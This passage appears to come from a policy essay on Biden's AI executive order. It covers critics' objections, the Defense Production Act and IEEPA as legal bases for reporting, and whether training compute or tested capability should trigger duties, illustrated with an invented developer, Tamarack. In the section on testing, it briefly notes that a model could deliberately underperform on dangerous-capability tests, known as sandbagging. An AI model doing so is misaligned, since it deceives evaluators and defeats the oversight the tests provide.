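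The angriest criticism concerned the police. Caitlin Seeley George (2023) of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called law enforcement a "gaping hole" in the order, which mainly asked for reports on the subject. She said reports were "miles away from the specific, strong regulatory directives" she thought necessary. She wanted to ban AI from making certain decisions, including whom to hire or fire, whom to identify as a suspect and how long to imprison someone. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* asked Congress to prohibit some uses of facial recognition and similar technology. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order but also found it insufficient on policing.

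Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to the order's call for a report from the attorney general on where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate. He told CNBC that this enthusiasm for AI might lead people to overlook whether a public service should use it at all. The order partly addressed his concern by also requiring the attorney general to recommend safeguards and limits on use, but those recommendations would not bind police forces.

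In March 2024, OMB issued its memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. The ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step" because it largely exempted intelligence agencies, made exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information and did not cover state agencies, even those that received federal money.

That October, Bagchi wrote in the Leadership Conference's *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action* that the policy covered only federal agencies and the technology they bought. He left out the reporting duty on developers, but his claim is nearly true of the systems his organisation cared about most, because private employers and landlords had few new obligations.

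Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the tests themselves. She told CNBC that red-teaming was like playing "whack-a-mole", because testers look for faults in a finished model and fix whatever they happen to find. She wanted more attention paid to disaggregated evaluation, which measures how well a model works for each group of people. A developer who used it early could discover, before an employer bought a hiring model, that the model treated older applicants badly.

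### Secret reports, independent regulators and money

Tim O'Reilly, who had helped propose a national registry of large models, praised the order after seeing only the announcement. After reading the text, O'Reilly (2023) wrote in *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* that the big companies had "hit a home run in heading off any effective regulation" for years. He had wanted them to disclose their sources of training data, their handling of complaints, their energy use and the misuse they detected among customers. The companies already measured much of this to run their services, so he thought they could report it regularly, under standards like those for company accounts.

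O'Reilly exaggerated in saying that the reporting duty would apply only to models trained with orders of magnitude more computing power than any existing one. The research group Epoch, which Henshall cites, estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the threshold amount. But O'Reilly was right that the order did not require companies to disclose their training data, as Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) confirms.

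Secrecy is easier to justify for some facts than for others. The Commerce Department might help the next attacker if it published Tamarack's virus tests. Publishing how a company handles complaints would carry no such danger, and a lawyer representing tenants or job applicants could use the information.

The order was also weak in dealing with some of the most relevant regulators, independent agencies such as the FTC that Congress created to make decisions at some distance from the president. In one sentence on tenant screening, the Federal Register text instructs the housing secretary to issue guidance, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. The order used similar language to ask the FTC to consider new rules on competition and consumer protection, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider AI's effects on communications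 networks.

Encouragement could be enough when a regulator already wanted to act. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. But the month before, voters in New Hampshire had received robocalls with an AI imitation of Biden's voice, and those calls probably hurried the commission more than the order did.

The president could not provide new money either, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* described the agencies that had to carry out the order as understaffed. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who had followed earlier executive orders on AI, told Scientific American that he could verify the completion of fewer than half the actions they required, and that less than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government.

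Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had worked with the administration on parts of the order, was more optimistic. He told Henshall that only one department had adopted a policy in line with Trump's 2019 order on AI because senior officials gave it little support, whereas Biden's order had the backing of the president's staff. He seems to have been right about the effort, since the White House counted more than 100 completed actions a year later. Many of these were reports and guidance, though, so critics who wanted enforceable rules could still argue that the order did too little.

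### The order's defenders

Kaushik told CNBC that Biden was trying to "extract extra mileage" from existing laws. Senator Schumer said, "Executive orders are limited, and the president and I agree we need legislation" (Common Dreams, 2023). That limit is a good answer to people who expected Biden to create a licensing agency by himself.

Existing law also gave people protections beyond those in the order. The tenant with the false match could dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and, with evidence of discrimination, could sue under the Fair Housing Act. In December 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years because its system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. Critics who wanted checks before deployment could reasonably cite this case too, because Rite Aid had stopped using the system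 in 2020 and the penalty came long after many of the mistakes.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, expected the rules for federal agencies to have a "trickle-down effect", because companies that changed a product for the government would often sell the same version to everyone. Bagchi hoped for this effect but did not think the public could count on it.

Defenders also said officials could tighten the order later. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a "big lead-in to regulation" because it would give the government so much information. The Commerce Department could change which models had to be reported, and section 4.3 included plans for compulsory guidelines for critical infrastructure. But changing the reporting threshold would not have given the department power over a model's release. In January 2024, *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy* (Turner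 Lee and Malamud, 2024) warned that without legislation the order's guidelines might remain "toothless and transitory". Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What the drafters could have changed

| Charge | How far the form of an order explains it | What the drafters could have added |
|---|---|---|
| No power to stop a release | Largely, since Congress had passed no law for the purpose | A procedure for officials to follow after an alarming report |
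| No duty to run tests | Partly, since the order relied on a power to demand information | A duty to say which dangers the company had not tested for, and why |
| Secret reports | Partly, since the Defense Production Act restricts publication | A public summary without sensitive details |
| Weak wording for independent regulators | Largely, by law and custom | Little that would bind them |
| No new money | Entirely | Fewer tasks, with the most important ones first |
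| No right to compensation | Entirely | Nothing without Congress |
| Few limits on police use of AI | Largely for state and local police, hardly at all for federal agents | Bans on particular uses by federal agencies |

Toner told Henshall that policing was "to a large extent, out of the executive branch's hands". That is true of state and local forces, but federal agents work for the president. In 2022, Biden used an executive order to restrict their use of chokeholds and unannounced raids, and he could have restricted their use of facial recognition in the same way.

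The drafters also had a way to influence private companies without licensing them. To make it harder for terrorists to buy dangerous DNA, the order directed agencies to require the laboratories they funded to use suppliers that screened their customers. The DC Journal op-ed called for similar pressure on AI developers. These companies depend less on research grants, but they sell to the government. Biden could have told agencies to buy frontier models only from companies that had tested them for the dangers in section 4.2, though a company willing to give up federal customers could have ignored the condition. Trump used this method in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality.

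## What the President could lawfully require

Biden could set terms for companies selling to the government, but he could bind other developers only through powers Congress had already granted. No statute mentioned frontier models, so the drafters relied on older laws: the Defense Production Act for American developers and an emergency-powers law for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Both gave him much clearer authority to demand information than to impose a general licensing requirement.

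### What the Defense Production Act contains

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. In 1953, Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The president lost powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three remaining titles. The table applies their main powers to Tamarack, the invented developer.

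| Part of the Act | What the president can do | What this could mean for Tamarack |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put government orders first and, within limits, allocate materials, services and facilities | It has to serve the Pentagon before other customers |
| Title III | Offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply | It gets help paying for a data centre |
| Title VII, section 705 | Demand information | It has to report on its models |
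| Title VII, section 708 | Protect voluntary agreements between companies from competition law | It can agree safety practices with its rivals |
| Title VII, section 721 | Block foreign takeovers that threaten national security | It cannot sell itself to certain buyers |

Biden's order did not cite a specific section of the Defense Production Act, but Chilson and the lawyers at Covington thought section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) was the most relevant. It lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from any person, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act. Congress later added that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

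If Tamarack refused to answer, the government could issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is also a crime, and the possible year in prison would probably worry Tamarack's executives more than the $10,000 fine. Lying in a report would be riskier than not sending one, because a separate law punishes false statements to federal officials with up to five years in prison.

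Tamarack could ask for its report to be kept confidential. Officials could then publish it only if the president found that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully leaked it would face the same maximum penalty as a company that refused to report.

BIS mostly uses section 705 for industrial surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires about things like companies' suppliers, finances and staff. These surveys remain routine. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back 3D printing for defence. Newsroom America files the announcement under the Act.

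Some surveys have been about security instead of shortages. In 2011, the Commerce Department used the Act to make telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, describe the foreign-made equipment in their networks, because officials feared Chinese spying. This survey is probably the best precedent for section 4.2, since the government wanted to know about a danger hidden inside private networks that were already working.

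BIS began with a survey for AI too, in January 2024. The administration was also looking to Congress for legislation, as Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have added quarterly AI reports to its existing industrial survey regulations.

### Two readings of section 705

Chilson told the House subcommittee that the Act was meant to get the government the materials and services it needs for defence. Section 4.2 instead required companies that might have no government contract to hand over confidential documents about products meant for ordinary customers. He argued that officials normally use industrial surveys to decide where to expand production, but Biden's order did not expand production.

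Twenty state attorneys general, led by Utah's, had also written to the Commerce Department about the order. In the passage Chilson quoted, they described section 4.2 as requiring companies "to conduct various tests". The order did not require this, and the difference matters legally because a power to obtain information doesn't obviously include a power to make a company run experiments to produce new information.

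Ashley Mehra, then a Yale law student, made a fuller legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. She accepted that section 705 is broadly worded, but stressed that the information must help officials enforce or administer the Act itself. She argued that Biden was collecting it to prepare for future regulation, and that AI was not in short supply.

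Mehra is right that the power has a limit. Without one, a president could question any business about anything. But some of her evidence comes from the wrong part of the order. The concerns she cites about discrimination, job losses and the labelling of AI-made content are in its opening statements of policy, while the first reports under section 4.2 were about security.

When BIS proposed the permanent rule, it argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI models, so officials needed to know whether American companies could supply models safe and reliable enough for defence. The order had prepared for this argument by saying the reports were meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Chilson objected that the order mentioned no threat to supply, but that phrase at least suggests one.

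The Act's definition of national defence also helps BIS because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, whether "physical or cyber-based". A report that a model can find flaws in a power grid's software is therefore fairly close to the Act's subject.

Chilson's claim that the Act applies only in emergencies is less convincing. Mehra herself quotes the Act's stated aim of meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", and section 705 doesn't require the president to declare an emergency. A 2026 bill to renew the Act would make a declared emergency or disaster a condition for using Title I's priority powers, a change that would be unnecessary if the whole Act already had that condition.

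A stronger objection concerns the order's word "ongoing". Industrial surveys had usually been single questionnaires on a defined subject, and quarterly reports with no end date look more like supervision. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows "reports" without limiting their number, so a judge would have had to choose between the statute's broad wording and the government's narrower past practice. In June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which somewhat weakened the position of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

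Even so, the order Mehra considers lawful is surprisingly close to section 4.2. She thinks courts would probably have upheld an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, provided it showed a clear link to national defence, a specific threat and a practical defence purpose. For the link to national defence, she relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision in which an appeals court struck down Clinton's order against federal contractors that permanently replaced strikers. The court did so because the order conflicted with labour law, so the case supports the need for such a link less strongly than she suggests.

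Mehra would also let a president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks. That requirement is more intrusive than anything in section 4.2 and harder to justify as a demand for information.

No court ruled on the reporting duty, and no developer is known to have sued over it, perhaps because the largest companies had already promised to do much of what the reports covered. Trump also revoked the order before BIS made its rule final. The January 2024 survey was probably lawful. It is less clear that the quarterly reports were, though the government could reasonably have justified those on weapons and hacking. It would have struggled most to justify questions about political bias, which have little to do with defence supply.

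### Why a licence needed Congress

Title I of the Act comes closest to a licensing power. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration steel, copper and aluminium. An inventive lawyer could argue that advanced chips are materials too, and that a president could therefore forbid Tamarack to train on them without approval.

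Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. These findings concern shortages, but an AI model could be just as dangerous if the Pentagon had all the chips it needed.

The same Act came up in the steel seizure case of 1952. It then allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Justice Black treated this as a reason why Truman could not rely on the statute. A president who assembled a licensing system from other parts of the Act, while Congress was still debating whether to have one, would risk a similar defeat.

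Courts would also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over how the country generates electricity. A year later, four months before Biden signed the AI order, the Court used the doctrine against his plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt.

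A general licence for frontier models would have been easy to challenge under the major questions doctrine, because it would have given officials control over the main products of a growing industry on the basis of an old supply law that no president had used in that way. Mehra thinks the reporting duty might also have raised a major question because of its cost and possible delays. That seems unlikely, given how little work BIS expected the reports to take.

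Requiring companies to report their opinions on contested subjects would have raised a separate problem under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Companies routinely have to give regulators facts, and a confidential report on a virus test is not very different from a drug company's report on side effects. But in September 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and disinformation. A developer that had to tell BIS what it considered politically biased could have made a similar objection.

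Requiring a licence to publish model weights would have raised the problem of prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. In 1999, an appeals court held that the government's export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent. Weights also look less like speech than source code does, because people cannot read them. But anyone wanting to publish a model would still have had a serious argument against a licence, and almost none against a duty to report.

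### Emergency powers over foreign customers

Sections 4.2(c) and (d), on cloud companies, relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. This law applies when the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and require records and reports about them.

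Biden used an existing national emergency instead of declaring a new one over AI. Obama had declared it in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, and Trump had used it in January 2021, on his last full day in office, to order rules on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers. Biden's order added reports on foreign customers' large training runs, which it tied to the same cyber threat.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) was a safer legal basis for the reports on foreign customers than section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because they fitted its stated purpose. It also carries heavier penalties, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. The government routinely uses IEEPA to forbid dealings with foreign countries or companies and then licenses exceptions. Without a new statute, Biden could probably have required cloud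 providers to get permission before serving some foreign customers, but he asked only for identity checks and reports.

IEEPA would have given the president little power over an American company training a model for American customers. It also bars the president from using it to regulate the exchange of "information or informational materials" with other countries, and a developer might argue that published weights qualify. Export controls have a separate statutory basis, so the Commerce Department could suspend Anthropic's models in June 2026 without using either of the laws behind Biden's order.

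In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not let Trump impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The decision probably doesn't affect the reporting requirements for cloud providers, since IEEPA expressly mentions reports. But it makes it harder for any president to claim a large new power over AI based on general words such as "regulate" or "allocate".

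### The Act since September 2025

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, 2025). Congress revived them that November, until 30 January 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the annual defence law passed in December then extended them to 30 September 2026.

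A stopgap spending law extended the Act next. The relevant section, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), only replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the House passed the law by 370 votes to 48 and that it took effect when the president signed it on 2 September. In early December 2026, the Act was therefore still in force, but it would expire within days unless Congress renewed it again. None of these extensions added anything about AI.

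It is not entirely clear how another lapse would affect section 705. The section gives the president the power to collect information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it among the permanent provisions. A company that received a survey during a lapse could argue that the power had expired with the rest of Title VII, and the government could point to the extra two years.

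The House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate. According to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, the bill would create a subcommittee to assess how AI and other new technologies affect defence supply chains. The subcommittee would give officials another source of advice, but it would not supervise developers.

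The second Trump administration has threatened to use the Act against an AI company. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The company had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials said they might use the Act to make it drop those limits. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk instead.

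Critics read the Act as mainly a procurement law, and on that reading it gives more support to a demand that Anthropic serve the military than to Biden's reporting requirement. The Pentagon, though, was asking for something far more intrusive than a report. Title I can put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, but Anthropic could have answered that it did not sell a version of Claude without those limits. The rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply.

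In September 2026, Trump said that the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws already gave the government enough power to deal with threats from AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warned nobody had tested such tools on frontier models.

### What would settle the question

A court could settle the dispute over reporting if the government demanded regular reports under section 705 and a developer refused. The court would have to decide whether information about a commercial model's dangers helps to administer a law about defence supply, and whether officials may keep demanding reports indefinitely. A ruling on an order like the Pentagon's would not settle either question, because it would concern Title I.

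When Congress next renews the Defense Production Act, it could add a sentence stating whether section 705 covers continuing reports on AI models. A general licensing requirement would need a separate law that created a regulator and set the grounds for refusing a licence. Courts would still have to decide whether the government may require permission to publish a model's weights.

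## Whether computing power or tested capability should trigger a duty

Any duty on developers, whether to file a report or to obtain a licence, needs a rule for deciding which models it covers. Order 14110 had two. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model was based mainly on what a model could do, while its interim reporting rule was based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A dangerous model could therefore meet the definition but fall below the reporting threshold.

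### The numbers in section 4.2

The text in the Federal Register set three thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own:

- Most models: more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, meaning operations on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part.
- Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses: more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure.
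- Computing clusters: a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, from machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The planned rules for cloud companies combined two computing thresholds. Under the interim test, a company would have had to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster that met the size threshold for reporting. The company would not have had to report a customer who spread the same work over several smaller clusters.

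Suppose Tamarack's new model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train but turned out to be poor at biology and hacking. Tamarack would still have had to report it, while a rival would not have had to report a model that took a quarter as many operations and could help design a pathogen. The biology threshold also fitted the definition badly, since a specialised model of protein sequences may have neither the broad training data nor the tens of billions of parameters that the definition requires.

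Commerce could have removed these mismatches when it set its own conditions for reporting. The order told Commerce to update those conditions regularly and did not require them to be based on compute. When BIS proposed its permanent rule in September 2024, it kept the 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ thresholds, raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the biology threshold.

### How large a training run that is

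Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a word or part of one), and C is the number of operations. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or about six in total. If Tamarack's model has a trillion parameters, its training reaches 10²⁶ operations after 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) tokens, or about 17 trillion.

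Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the active parameters. If Tamarack's model used 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, it would reach the threshold only after training on about 330 trillion tokens. An advertised parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer had to report.

Suppose a cluster at the reporting threshold runs at 40% of its peak, because its chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. It performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would pass the biology threshold in 42 minutes. A cluster half the size could train a reportable model in 58 days, but the cluster itself would not need to be reported.

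*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second, so a reportable cluster would have needed about 320,000 of them. Nvidia's later H100 is roughly three times as fast, so about 100,000 would have been enough. But an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the order did not specify which to count. If 8-bit operations counted, the number would have fallen to 50,000.

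### The case for counting compute

Biden's advisers thought computing power was central to AI long before they wrote the order. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of this between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the "scaling laws". These laws describe the measured fall in a model's loss, its error in predicting text, as the developer adds compute. They explain why officials would base a threshold on compute, but not why they chose 10²⁶.

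Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make a detailed case for using compute as a first filter. Its great advantage is that officials can ask about security while there is still time to improve it. A large training run is so expensive that a developer such as Tamarack has to plan it carefully, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will use before it starts.

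Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test result. Tamarack could stay below the threshold by training for less time, but with the same methods it would get a weaker model. It could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities and lose almost nothing. A cloud company can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data.

The threshold spared small firms because training runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, and that of a 10²⁵ run at $7 million. They assumed cheap chip rental and left out staff and experiments, so the full cost would have been higher. Few start-ups or university laboratories could have reached the threshold by accident.

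They admit that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually means lower loss, lower loss usually means a more capable model, and a more capable model is usually more dangerous, but there are exceptions at each step. They would therefore use compute to decide which developers must report and test, and use the test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. They think the order mostly did this, because it required reports above the compute threshold but no fixed safeguards.

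Their argument supports the order's use of a computing threshold more than the level at which it was set. They write that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, because applying them unnecessarily burdens the developer more. Biden attached a light duty to a very high threshold, ten times the EU's, although the EU's duties are heavier. Since each company had so little paperwork, the government could have set a lower threshold and accepted some unnecessary reports.

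### The case against

Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, published the main criticism of these thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. She expected hard-coded thresholds to fail and pointed out that neither the American nor the European rules justified their numbers. Researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could say whether 10²⁶ operations was too high or too low.

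Her best-known evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This comparison exaggerates the problem because the rules count compute, not parameters, and Meta trained its small model on far more data. By the formula above, with 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute, though it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold difference could still put the better model below a threshold and the worse one above it.

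Llama-3 8B was also the newer model by about seven months. Comparing models from different times shows that an old threshold goes out of date, but not that small models lead the field at any one moment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this point, arguing that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This was a strong defence of compute thresholds in 2024.

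Hooker also objected that training compute leaves out what happens after training. A developer can let a model write out many steps of reasoning or try several answers before choosing one, which may make it much more capable without any more training. The rules also didn't explain what to count. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, recommends clearer guidance on how to count compute. Cohere had a commercial interest in the rules, but anyone who has to certify a number to the government would want to know how to calculate it.

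Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds. If crossing one only leads to a report, a crude measure may be good enough. This addresses her examples of large, unimpressive models, whose developers would only have to file an unnecessary report, but not the danger of a small, capable model, because officials might never ask its developer anything.

### The threshold in 2025 and 2026

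The first publicly known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold, appeared just after the order was revoked. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The threshold could still have triggered reports earlier, because companies had to report planned training runs as well as finished models.

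Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, most of them from before mid-2025. Only two of the models with numerical estimates pass the order's threshold. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10²⁵.

These figures are uncertain because most companies keep the amount of compute they use secret. When Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores for models whose true figures it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the model's true figure would be above the threshold.

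In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. If these projections are right, a threshold written for a few exceptional models will eventually cover many ordinary ones.

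Some of the best models have stayed below the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick as saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and that future models would be much bigger. But on 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

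According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish said that better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress. He warned that using only a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss strong models, and said this threshold had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. The company benefits from a reputation for efficiency, but McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

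His statement weakens the case for the order's threshold more than any of Hooker's examples, because it concerns models that were at the frontier when they were released. Counting more of the training would not fix the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. At the time, those stages usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figures already include them.

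A commenter there added that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the order's threshold would have caught the model whose hacking ability alarmed Amodei. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says extra compute probably contributed to the jump in ability of Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic credited human research. A compute threshold may therefore still catch the most dangerous model of its year while missing several that are nearly as dangerous.

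More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Other companies had put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods.

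In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* described a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model from China, at predicting code, research papers and mathematical reasoning that were not in the training data. Magic's model used about one-fiftieth of the operations, and Magic, a small American company, put the cost at about $500,000. The result shows that a fixed number of operations can be a poor guide to a model's quality, though it does not show that Magic's model would be equally good at hacking after further training.

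Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its answers to train a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher while falling below the threshold. If Tamarack trained both, the government would at least know about the teacher. But if a foreign company trained the teacher and published it, an American company could train the student without anyone reporting either model.

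*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends changes to the law to deal with such methods. One possible rule is to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but this would be hard to apply when a developer had used millions of answers from somebody else's model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so even a much lower threshold would not catch someone who adapted a published model for a dangerous task.

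Reasoning at run time has also become normal practice since Hooker wrote. Epoch AI found that models began improving nearly twice as fast from about April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived and developers began using more reinforcement learning. Although the timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the faster progress, it suggests that a rule based only on the main training run would miss an increasingly important source of ability.

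Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best model with downloadable weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. A compute threshold that catches the first dangerous model can therefore give defenders some warning before a downloadable model matches it, but officials would have to act quickly.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* called the order's threshold a "plausible first draft" for getting the main laboratories to talk to the government. It questioned whether such thresholds would work for more burdensome rules, partly because developers were learning to spread training across many locations. The total operations would stay the same, but no single cloud company would see all of them, which weakens Heim and Koessler's argument about checking.

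### Testing for dangerous abilities

The government cares about what a model can do, so it could test for that directly, as Trump's 2026 order proposes with classified benchmarks. With a good test, the duty would apply to Magic's next model however little it cost, but not to a huge model with no dangerous skills.

However, Tamarack can test a model only once it exists, so if the duty to guard the weights begins only after a bad result, a thief may already have copied them. The company could test partly trained versions, but an ability may appear between two tests. Heim and Koessler considered forecasts of future abilities too unreliable to replace testing.

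A test can also miss a dangerous capability. Volunteers who plan a workable virus with a model's help demonstrate the danger, but their failure wouldn't rule it out, because a more skilful team might still succeed. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the model's answer. A company could choose easy tests, and either the company or the model itself could deliberately lower the model's score, which researchers call sandbagging.

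These failures would matter more if test results triggered the duty than if developers only had to report them. Under section 4.2, a developer above the computing threshold that skipped its biology tests still had to describe its training and security. If only a bad test result brought developers under the rules, that developer could avoid them altogether by not testing. Outside testing would reduce the temptation to do so, but someone would first have to decide which models to test.

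### Looking at the company

A duty could instead cover companies above a certain revenue, as some state laws do, or above a certain level of spending on AI development. Before training began, officials would know which companies were covered, and accountants already know how to audit the figures. The duty could then apply to every serious model a covered company made, including small and distilled ones. This suits an industry in which much of the compute goes into experiments rather than one large training run.

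Revenue is a weaker measure than spending. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, while a retailer with huge sales may train only a shopping assistant. Spending tracks AI development more closely, but companies buy chips both to develop models and to serve customers, so they could dispute how much of the spending counts as development. They could also move research into a separate firm unless the rule counted affiliates together.

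Neither measure would catch a small group with an unusually efficient method. Magic spent about $4 million scaling up its model and says the result predicted text better than every public base model it tested. A spending threshold low enough to include that run would also cover many companies working on harmless products.

### Other measures

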